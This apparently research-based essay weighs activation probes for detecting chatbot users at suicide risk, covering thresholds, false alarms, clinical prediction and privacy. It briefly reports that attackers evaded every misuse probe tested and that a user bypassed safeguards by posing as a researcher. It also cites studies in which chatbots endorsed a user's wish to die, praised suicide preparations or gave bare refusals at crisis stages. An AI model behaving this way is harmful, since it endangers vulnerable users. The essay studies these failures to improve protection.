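The strict threshold is better under Google's weights, while the loose one is better under equal weights. Missing a user in crisis could result in a death, which is a reason to use the loose threshold, at least if the action it triggers is harmless.

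A loose threshold causes fewer problems when a slower second check follows it. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system does nothing when the probe's score is below the lower one, acts when it is above the upper one, and has a language model judge the text when it is in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash every time. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the savings. For an action more serious than showing a helpline number, it would make sense to check the highest scores as well, since a probe can give text a very high score because of the word "emergency".

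These findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini, so reading activations at the scale of a major chatbot is practical. Besides ordinary traffic, the team needed harmless requests that closely resembled attacks, some of which security experts wrote and labeled. A distress detector would need similar examples, including messages from social workers, crime novelists, people worried about a friend, and grieving people who are well supported. Determined attackers still got past every detector the team tested. Some distressed users would also hide what they are planning if they knew what triggered the detector, though most aren't trying to defeat it.

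### From a score to an action

A trigger can start anything from a small change of tone to a phone call, and a false alarm does more harm when the response is stronger.

| Action | What happens to a user who didn't need it |
|---|---|
| Gentler wording, or a question about how the user is | A slightly odd reply |
| Crisis resources on the screen | An irrelevant notice |
| A switch to a model trained for such conversations | A change of manner, perhaps in the middle of a task |
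| Review by a person | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Contact with a relative, friend or emergency service | Possibly a serious breach of trust |

A single threshold can't suit every protective action, because a score that justifies asking a kind question may be far too low to justify calling the user's mother. The developer could set a separate threshold for each action and require a second check before any action that involves another person.

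A single score also doesn't show why an alarm went off. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to recognise many small elements in a model's activations, such as making a threat or asking for personal information. People then write rules that combine these elements with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule applies to a stretch of the conversation and specifies an action, which can be stopping the model, giving a prepared reply or steering the activations. When a rule fires, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it.

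This would suit vulnerability, which depends on how circumstances combine. A rule for the dog message might be "ask how the user is if they are giving away something precious and have also expressed hopelessness or said goodbye". Each element is harmless alone, so someone giving away a dog only because they are moving house wouldn't meet the condition. However, Rozenfeld and colleagues' elements describe what the model is doing, so a developer would have to build new ones for the user's circumstances. The researchers also tested only whether their rules detected the right conversations, not whether the actions helped.

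### Reading the model's persona instead

A trigger can protect a vulnerable user by measuring the model's state instead of the user's. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model had moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the model's normal replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

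They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their normal character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that caused the most drift. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

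In a test on Qwen 3 32B, the further the model had drifted from its normal assistant character, the more often it answered a harmful request (a correlation of 0.39–0.52). Drift doesn't always lead to harm, though. For example, a model playing an angel is about as far from its normal character as one playing a demon.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use a method they call activation capping:

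new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the activation's position is 6, the formula's minimum term is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the term is −2, so the formula adds 2 × v and brings the position up to 5. The researchers apply this at every token in a block of later layers, using 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. Unlike ordinary steering, which pushes every activation, capping doesn't change activations already in the normal range.

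Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, and it did not lower scores on separate tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The evidence for vulnerable users is limited to a few replayed conversations. In one, a user becomes convinced that they are awakening a conscious AI and mentions that their family is worried. Qwen's uncapped reply included the sentence "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, the reply expressed doubt about the theory and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama's uncapped reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped reply treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

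The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how the user would have responded to the better replies. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these replies were the best possible, and they say that using the method in a real product remains an open challenge. Unlike a distress probe, capping doesn't require judging whether the user is in danger, so it can't mislabel a cheerful person as suicidal. But it also can't prompt a helpline referral when a user is in distress and the chatbot is behaving normally.

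### What companies do now

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their chatbots to respond carefully and run separate systems to detect users in crisis. Neither company mentions activations when it describes those systems.

Anthropic comes closest to ruling out internal probes. *Protecting well-being of users*, its post from December 2025, describes a small AI model that "scans the content" of conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm, which sounds like a text classifier. If the model detects such signs, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide risk that the banner is also meant to appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress or is writing fiction centred on suicide. A probe that confused these people with a suicidal user would not be tracking the user's own state. This confusion hardly matters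 for a banner, because someone worried about a friend may also want the helpline number.

The rest depends on Claude's judgement, which Anthropic shapes through training and the system prompt. In the December tests, without the system prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. Anthropic also had the models continue, from partway through, real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. These models are now a year old, but the results show that tests on single messages can miss problems that appear in longer conversations.

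OpenAI has had the same difficulty. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported the company's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company responded by training ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier warning signs. For signs from separate chats, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. Activations don't carry over between conversations, so an internal trigger would also need saved notes or scores.

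OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs came from separate conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement might mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Graders gave the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make ChatGPT wary of a user for no good reason.

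ChatGPT already uses much of the ladder of actions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it can suggest a break, show local helplines, and refuse to give instructions for self-harm while pointing to support. If "automated monitoring systems" detect a serious concern, trained people review the conversation and can alert a contact the user chose in advance. OpenAI doesn't say what these systems analyze. It aims to finish each review within an hour, which is quick for a human check, but someone in immediate danger may need help sooner.

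Google is therefore the only one of the three companies known from these accounts to act on activations in a public chatbot, and it does so to stop misuse. The technology alone can't explain why there is no similar system for distress. Text classifiers may work well enough, and they don't need retraining whenever the chatbot's activations change.

### Which actions help

An accurate trigger is useful only if the response it triggers helps the user. Refusing to talk is the easiest response to automate and probably one of the worst. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 real cases of harm involving chatbots into 2,160 invented scenarios covering suicide, psychosis, anorexia and three other conditions. Four models replied to users whose condition worsened step by step, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply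 improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

The researchers sorted the 51,693 harmful replies into clusters. One cluster of 810 replies consisted almost entirely of the sentence "I can't help with that", and 98.4% of them came from Llama 4 Maverick. About two in five of the 810 came at the fourth stage of a crisis, when the user most needed help. These replies offered no explanation or helpline number.

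But bare refusals made up less than 2% of the harmful replies. Replies that played down the user's distress made up 35%, and many others were warm and encouraging about something dangerous. One user had set the utility bills to pay automatically, written down passwords and put the deed to the house in a folder for a niece. As in the message about the dog, each step has an innocent explanation. Gemma 3's reply called this practical and brave. The reply was already gentle, so making the model gentler would not have helped.

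In another scenario, a teenager describes shoving her father, who hit a table and went quiet. GPT-5's reply included questions about whether he was conscious and breathing and whether she was hurt, an instruction to call the emergency services, and advice on staying safe. The reply is good because it fits the situation, which a prepared message about helplines would not have done. Llama again produced only a refusal, but this time GPT-5-mini rated it as neutral, so its ratings of refusals weren't entirely consistent.

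GPT-5-mini also had more information than the chatbots. Its instructions described the scenario and how it was expected to end, so some replies it rated as harmful may have been reasonable given only what the user had written. A good reply also couldn't make the user feel better, because the researchers had written all the user's messages in advance. The study shows which replies a well-informed judge rates as harmful, but not how they would affect a person.

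All four models did worse at the first stage of a crisis than at the next three. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76% of the time at the first stage and 93% at the fourth, and Gemma's rose from 44% to 68%. Two of the models did even worse at a fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had. An early trigger could therefore help a good deal at the first stage, where the signs are weakest, but it would also raise the most false alarms there.

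The evidence is better for putting people in touch with other people. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* says that studies consistently find crisis counselling reduces distress. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), suicide-prevention experts say that human connection is critical. But this evidence is about talking to a counsellor or a friend, and a banner helps only if the user acts on it. NPR also found that Trusted Contact can be hard to set up for someone already in crisis.

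Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should remain supportive after a referral, because feeling heard and being less isolated help to stabilise a person in crisis. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's work with ThroughLine, which runs a network of helplines, on more nuanced replies about self-harm so that Claude doesn't simply refuse. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude provided crisis resources when users showed signs of an emergency, but couldn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer the user elsewhere.

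None of these companies has published a comparison of how users fare after different actions. A trial could randomly show flagged users either a banner or a banner plus a personal question from the chatbot, then measure how many contact a helpline and how they feel a week later. Everyone would get the helpline number, so the trial wouldn't withhold help from anyone.

For a signal as weak as the dog message, the best action is probably to ask a question, as it is for a clinician whose at-risk patient plans to re-home a pet. The chatbot can write the note to the landlord and ask how the user feels about parting with the dog. If the user is only moving house, the question adds one unnecessary line to the reply. If the user is at risk, the answer will give any detector, whether it reads text or activations, much more evidence.

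## How often such a trigger would be wrong

Very few users are at acute risk of suicide in any given week. Even if an internal trigger caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about seven in eight of its alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the system does in response to an alarm.

The argument for building such a trigger has five premises:

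1. The model's activations carry a signal of users' distress or danger.
2. The signal tracks which users need help, not just which texts are sad.
3. A threshold chosen on test data still works on new conversations.
4. The signal adds something to what a classifier could get from the text.
5. Acting on the alarms does more good than the errors do harm.

Probes clearly detect something related to distress, so the first premise is fairly certain. But the argument depends on all five premises, and the other four are much less certain.

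### Which users need help

Existing distress probes miss distress expressed through metaphor, flag mental-health advocates as distressed and tend to overrate the distress in calm posts. Role-play adds both false alarms and missed cases. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companion chatbots treat vulnerable users, started with 553 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. It kept 145 after excluding conversations that were too short and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. A trigger in a live product would also have to score conversations like the 408 that were excluded, and a character's despair can read just like a user's.

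Ignoring fiction would also be a mistake. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn. While suicidal, he got round a chatbot's safeguards by saying he wasn't suicidal and was a student doing research. A trigger that ignored every message with such an explanation would have missed him.

Language models can recognise at least some harmless requests about suicide. In Anthropic's tests from December 2025, Claude models refused at most 0.075% of benign requests, such as questions about suicide-prevention research. But the test messages were synthetic, and the tests measured refusals rather than false alarms from a trigger. The figure also excludes fiction, which Anthropic grouped with ambiguous requests, and its post gives no figure for that group.

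How a user frames a problem can change how much a model reads into it. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) tested seven small models on 653 ambiguous concerns without explicit crisis language, each rewritten in five ways, for example as formal documentation or as a matter of institutional procedure. It measured how often the models inferred more about the user than the message stated. Gemma-9B did so in 63% of its replies to the documentation version, and several models did so less often with the institutional version. However, the paper's description of its regression reports the opposite effect for documentation, so it is safer to conclude that framing matters than to say which frame raises the rate.

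Bedoui and colleagues also trained probes to predict these replies and tested them on a frame left out of training. Balanced accuracy was 0.72–0.83 (chance is 0.5), but a classifier that used only the words also did well. The probes predicted the style of the reply, not the user's distress. Still, if the model represents a user differently depending on whether they are "documenting" a problem or asking for advice, a trigger that relies on that representation could easily be inconsistent too.

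Much less is known about dialect and culture. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed statistical models that mostly used health records. Only 6% of the models and validations came from outside North America, Europe and Australia, whereas 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by Saltz and Leibowicz. No one seems to have tested a distress probe across dialects. There is reason to expect differences, because the depression model that worked on White people's Facebook posts barely worked on Black people's.

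### A threshold on new conversations

The best evidence on whether thresholds transfer comes from probes for harmful requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open-weight models with 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then set each model's threshold to catch about 95% of a second set of harmful requests. Schwarz then tested the probes on 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying a malicious program and analysing it after an attack.

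These are the results for the main set of 70 pairs, with the thresholds unchanged:

| | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The broad test wasn't easy, since it included 250 harmless requests written to look dangerous, but the probes' results on it still didn't predict their results on the matched pairs.

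The probes still scored the harmful request higher in 83–93% of pairs. But a trigger compares each message with a fixed threshold, not with the other request in its pair. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 6 and 4 in another. A threshold of 5 also blocks the legitimate request at 7, and a threshold of 8 misses the harmful one at 6. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%.

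Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data missed many harmful requests instead. They caught only 20–67% of them, while wrongly blocking at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. On the three models Schwarz tested this way, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 on pairs left out of training. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also scored 0.930–0.982 on two other collections. So the activations contained the distinction, but the probes hadn't learned it from the broad training data.

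A distress probe trained only on desperate messages and requests for spreadsheet formulas could fail in the same way, flagging a social worker writing about a client as readily as a user in danger. Training it on matched pairs of these last two kinds of message would address this.

But Schwarz did not test distress, and the comparison has other limits. The requests were synthetic single messages in English, labelled by one person. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as having the same form of request. More importantly, the difference between a harmful request and a legitimate one was in the text, whereas a message like the one about the dog may give no clue to the user's state.

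Updating the chatbot can also invalidate a threshold. Schwarz set the threshold the same way for every model and got 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 66.4 for Mistral 7B. These are different models, not two versions of one, so the gap is little help in estimating how far an update would move the scores. But an old probe would still score every message after an update, and nobody would notice from the scores alone that their meaning had changed. A company would therefore need to retrain the probe and retest the threshold before each release.

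Such a trigger may also change what users disclose. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* notes that patients often conceal or deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt. Some people tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing such thoughts because they fear being hospitalised against their will. If users learn that telling a chatbot can lead to a phone call, some will presumably stop doing it.

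Nobody seems to have measured how many users would change how they write if they knew about the detector. A detector validated on conversations from before users knew about it would look more reliable than it is.

### What activations add to the words

Schwarz also trained word-based classifiers on the same requests, which gives some evidence on whether using activations helps. With broad training data, the word-based classifiers' AUROC fell from about 0.98 to 0.54–0.57, which is close to guessing and even worse than the probes. With matched training data, it recovered to about 0.955, not far below the probes' 0.980–0.995. In a separate comparison, activations had no measurable advantage over simple text features.

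Activations therefore seem to help most when the training data are poor, which is useful because good data on distress are scarce. But the classifiers in this comparison only counted words or short runs of letters. A company would more likely use a small language model, which is much harder to outperform.

*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared simple and elaborate models for predicting suicide attempts from health records. Their AUROCs were all between 0.846 and 0.858. An attempt followed 11.1% of the visits that the most elaborate model scored in its top 1%, compared with 10.4% for the original simple model. More detailed information about a patient did not necessarily improve the forecast much, and the same could be true of more detailed information about a message.

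A probe could still be worth using because it is cheaper to run than a text classifier. The argument for the trigger should then be that it saves money at the same accuracy, which is easier to defend than the claim that it finds users the classifier would miss.

### Rare danger and many false alarms

The share of alarms that are right depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the share p of cases that are truly at risk:

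positive predictive value = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

If 0.15% of 1,000,000 conversations involve acute risk, a trigger that detects 95% of those 1,500 conversations catches 1,425 and misses 75. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only 12.5% of its 11,410 alarms are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises the share of correct alarms to 59%.

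The figure of 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which still seems to be the latest published estimate. It counts users, not conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The corresponding figure for messages is 0.05%, and it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. OpenAI published estimates for psychosis and mania as well. Assuming 95% detection throughout, these are the shares of alarms that would be right:

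| What the trigger judges | Share with signs of risk | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12.5% | 59% |
| Users, psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 40% |
| Messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Messages, psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% |

A trigger that judges every message also gets many chances to be wrong about the same person. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of setting it off, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. (This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, so that a few crime novelists would get most of them.)

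Small differences in the false-alarm rate between groups also matter. If the rate were 0.1% for speakers of one dialect and 0.3% for speakers of another, 59% of alarms would be correct for the first group but only 32% for the second.

All these numbers overstate the detector's accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe caught 43% of cases, not 95%. With a 43% detection rate, only 6% of alarms about users would be right.

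The base rate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably, and acknowledges that useful detection means tolerating some false positives. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would make up two-thirds of a 0.15% estimate. The estimate also leaves out anyone who hides their intentions completely, because it can only count people whose messages reveal them.

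### What clinics have learned about prediction

Psychiatrists have faced the same problem for decades. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which Alex Pokorny tried to predict which patients would die by suicide. Of the high-risk predictions, 96.3% were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group.

Better computers have not changed this much. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models, based on more than 14 million people. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but when most of them predicted a suicide, they were right at most 1% of the time. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 more recent studies. The algorithms flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide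 and 5% of those who did not. Of everyone flagged, 6% died by suicide.

They sum up an algorithm by its likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The pooled values were between 6.5 and 9.9. The table shows what a slightly better algorithm, with a ratio of 10, would achieve in different populations:

| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Share of alarms that are right |
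|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The trigger with 95% detection and 1% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of 95, far beyond anything in the pooled clinical results.

The comparison is a little unfair to chatbots, since the clinical algorithms forecast what a person will do months later, mostly from records. A trigger has the easier task of recognising danger now, sometimes from a user who says they have a plan. But if the aim is to act only on users who would otherwise come to harm, the trigger must also forecast, and over a much shorter period, in which fewer people come to harm. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* found that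 among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, about 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, but only 0.2% within seven days.

Clinical studies of self-harm that compared selected cases with selected controls had a pooled AUROC of 0.93 and a detection rate of 82%. Studies that followed whole groups of patients had an AUROC of 0.80 and a detection rate of 46%. Some of the selected controls were healthy people, who are presumably easier to distinguish from patients in crisis than other patients are. The datasets behind many distress probes have the same weakness, because half of their texts are about self-harm and half are not.

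Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that 41 of 167 prediction models were trained on artificially balanced data, and that only one of the 41 was then adjusted back to the real base rate. A logistic probe trained on equal numbers of distressed and calm users might give a message a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. Where only 0.15% of users are at risk, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 74, a probability of 1.3%, so reading the score as a 90% chance of danger would greatly overstate the risk.

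### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth having

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate to use for screening people or deciding who gets treatment. They argue that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should get a proper assessment and effective aftercare, whatever their score. Nielssen and colleagues also argue that all patients should get an adequate standard of care.

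Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), however, argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a low positive predictive value may not be a problem if the action is harmless and has other benefits. They cite an economic study of US primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective even if only 0.8% of alarms about suicide attempts were right, or 0.07% of alarms about deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%.

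In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental-health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicides. That makes the scores useful for deciding who should get a limited number of appointments. But only 0.26% of these high-scoring patients died by suicide within 90 days, so it would be a mistake to treat each of them as about to die.

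The disagreement is easier to resolve once the action is fixed. An alarm is worth acting on when

share right × benefit of a right alarm > share wrong × harm of a wrong one

If 12.5% of alarms are correct, a correct alarm must do more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm for the alarms to be worthwhile overall. At the 4.5% rate for messages, it must do about 21 times as much. Asking a friendly question or giving a helpline number probably meets both thresholds, if it does any good at all, but calling the police may well meet neither.

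Saltz and Leibowicz explain that forced rescue is risky because police can be dangerous to the person they come to help, especially if that person belongs to a minority group that faces more police violence. Fear of being detained in hospital also keeps some people from calling a helpline. As far as they knew in early 2026, no major chatbot company contacted the police about users at risk of self-harm. They add that people can move towards a crisis and back out of it within a single conversation, so an alarm that was right when it went off may be wrong by the time someone acts on it.

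Human review reduces these harms, but at five minutes each, the 11,410 alarms from a million conversations would take about 950 hours to check. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing ones. More false alarms would make users in real danger wait longer for review.

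Missing a user can leave them worse off than having no trigger at all if other people rely on it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such misses in a system already in use. Parents who expect an alert may take silence as a sign that their child is fine. Spittal and colleagues have the same worry about hospitals, where a low score can be falsely reassuring.

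Internal triggers therefore have a fairly narrow use. A chatbot can be kind to everyone without a trigger, and no trigger is likely to be accurate enough to justify forceful action on its own. Triggers are better suited to actions in between, such as showing a helpline number, asking a direct question or starting a second check. These actions would annoy people if they happened in every conversation, but they do little harm when they happen by mistake. The fifth premise is plausible for them even when most alarms are wrong.

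### An evaluation that would settle it

A convincing test of reliability would follow real, consenting users who rate how they feel as they chat. Clinicians who hadn't seen the scores would interview some of these users soon afterwards. The researchers would fix the probe and its threshold in advance, then compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same data and set to the same false-alarm rate.

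Getting enough data would be hard. On three of the five models, the original probes in Schwarz's study wrongly blocked none of the 250 harmless requests in the broad test, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, with 95% detection and 0.15% of users at risk, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing a probe on about 3,000 harmless conversations without any false alarms. These should include plenty of fiction, professional questions and worries about friends. Researchers should report the false-alarm rate for each of these groups separately, and also for a sample with the groups in their natural proportions.

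Misses are even harder to count. In the example with a million conversations, the 75 missed cases are among 988,590 conversations that raised no alarm, or about one in 13,000, so interviewing a random sample of these users would find almost none of them. Researchers could instead interview more of the people who scored just below the threshold or whom a different detector had flagged, and weight the results to match the whole population. This would still miss people who scored low on every detector, so a long-term survey of a large group of users would be a useful check.

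The researchers should report detection and false-alarm rates separately for different languages, dialects and age groups. They should tell some users plainly that the monitoring exists and tell others only what consent requires, to see whether the plain notice makes users disclose less. They should also repeat the test after a model update, first with the old probe and threshold and then with a retrained probe and a new threshold.

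Even if the trigger were accurate, showing that it helps anyone would require a randomised trial of the company's existing safeguards with and without it. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no comparable trial for any suicide prediction model, although clinics were making such predictions long before chatbots existed.

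## The privacy cost of reading a user's state

If a model's activations reflect despair while it drafts the note to the landlord, nobody has learned anything about the user yet. How much privacy the user loses depends mostly on what happens next. The process involves four acts, and a company can stop after any of them.

| Act | In the dog message | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring | The model's activations reflect possible despair while it writes | The reply, which may be gentler |
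| Extracting | A probe turns the activations into a score of 0.8 | A number that software can act on |
| Storing | The company saves the score with the user's account | A record that outlasts the conversation |
| Passing on | A reviewer, parent, advertiser or police officer learns of it | Knowledge that the company can't take back |

### Whether extraction is free

A company could argue that extracting a user's state doesn't reduce their privacy, because the company already has the text, the model has already computed the activations, and the probe only reads them.

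This assumes that the model has made the inference, which is often doubtful. A probe can detect traces of information that the model barely uses, and in such cases the judgement that the user may be suicidal might not exist until the probe produces it.

Even when the model has already inferred a user's state, storing that inference as a score makes it practical to search for users at risk across many conversations. A single database query can replace reading a million conversations, which would take one person about 40 working years at five minutes each.

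A regulator has considered a similar argument. In 2014, the UK charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, a Twitter plug-in that emailed subscribers when someone they followed posted phrases that suggested distress. Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter (printed in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *ICO*, 2015). It reasoned that the software singled people out to treat them differently, and that an alert from a respected suicide charity carries more weight than the tweet itself. By this reasoning, a flag adds new information about a person even if the tweets that triggered it were already public.

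The argument works in one case, when software computes a score, shows a helpline number and then erases the score. The user gives up little more privacy than they would to a chatbot that offers the number unprompted.

### Whether every readout is surveillance

The opposite view, that any readout of a user's state is surveillance, has some merit. Users can't see the probe or check that the company erases the scores, and a company that already scores everyone needs only a small software change to start saving them. Users who think they may be watched can also become more guarded, even if nobody is watching.

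Taken literally, though, this view implies that spam filters and the text classifier behind Anthropic's helpline banner are also unacceptable. It puts a score that lasts for a second in the same category as a visit from the police. Most users would care a great deal about the difference between the two, so it seems better to judge each of the four acts separately and ask who could learn what from it.

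### What activations add to the text

Text alone reveals a lot about its writer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used a small embedding model to convert more than a million Reddit comments into vectors, then trained simple classifiers to predict what the writers had said about themselves elsewhere on the site. On average, the classifiers' macro-F1 exceeded that of always guessing the most common group by about 0.25 for gender and for whether the writer was from the US, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20–0.23 for personality traits.

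These gains are probably higher than they would be for typical comments, because Agarwalla and Sayer ran the full test only on combinations of trait and community that had looked promising in earlier runs. Still, a company that kept the text could make such inferences even if probes were banned.

Using a model's activations mainly lowers the price of reading a user's state. A reading with a probe costs almost nothing, so a company has little financial reason to limit readings to users who give cause for concern.

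Keeping only the score also saves storage space. LLaMa2Chat-13B uses 5,120 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation take up about 10 megabytes. The text takes up about 5 kilobytes, and the score only a few bytes. A company could easily delete the text and keep the score. If the score came from a misread joke, the user would then have no way to show that.

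Storing activations instead of text would not make a conversation anonymous either, because decoders and natural language autoencoders can turn activations into descriptions. If a user's records leak, a description with made-up details may be worse for them than an accurate transcript.

A readout of a user's state gives a company the most new information when the company can't otherwise see the conversation. Suppose a service ran its model on sealed hardware so that staff could never read the messages. If a distress score left that hardware, it would be the only thing the company knew about the user's state of mind, and the user would suffer a real loss of privacy.

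### How a score can do harm

Reading a user's emotional state from a model's internals would be most valuable when the user hasn't said how they feel, as when someone in despair asks a chatbot only about a landlord. These are also the cases where it would invade privacy most, because the user hasn't chosen to reveal the feeling. Someone who writes "I want to die" has at least chosen to tell the chatbot.

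Wrong labels do more damage the longer they last. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a small share of users each week, with errors that are independent from week to week. The table shows how many users who were never at risk would have a false flag on their account at any one time.

| How long the company keeps a flag | At 0.1% false alarms a week | At 1% false alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% | 1% |
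| Four weeks | 0.4% | 4% |
| One year | 5% | 41% |

In practice the errors would cluster on the same people, so fewer people would get a false flag, but some would get one repeatedly. A saved flag can also lead to another. If the software inserts "possible suicide risk" into the user's next conversation, the model's activations will reflect those words, and the probe may flag the user again without any new evidence.

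A distress score would also be useful to sellers. Jiang and colleagues found that several models used customers' stated money problems or anxiety to push a product. A company that stored these scores could put the same pressure on customers who had not mentioned their troubles. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) describes companies that infer health information from people's digital traces and use it for targeted advertising. It adds that large internet platforms are generally not subject to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records.

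People may also stop talking. This would hurt most those who tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

Alerts to other people can do the most harm, because they can't be undone. A parent who gets an alert may be the reason a teenager is desperate, and a partner the user chose as an emergency contact may have since become violent. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law-review article, lists unnecessary confinement and violent confrontations with police among the risks of predicting suicide with AI. It also warns that such predictions could raise the risk of suicide.

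### Facebook's alerts to the police

In 2017, Facebook announced that it was using AI to look for users at risk of suicide. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), the system gave a risk score to everything users posted. If the software or another user flagged a post, a human reviewer looked at it, and the company could then contact the police.

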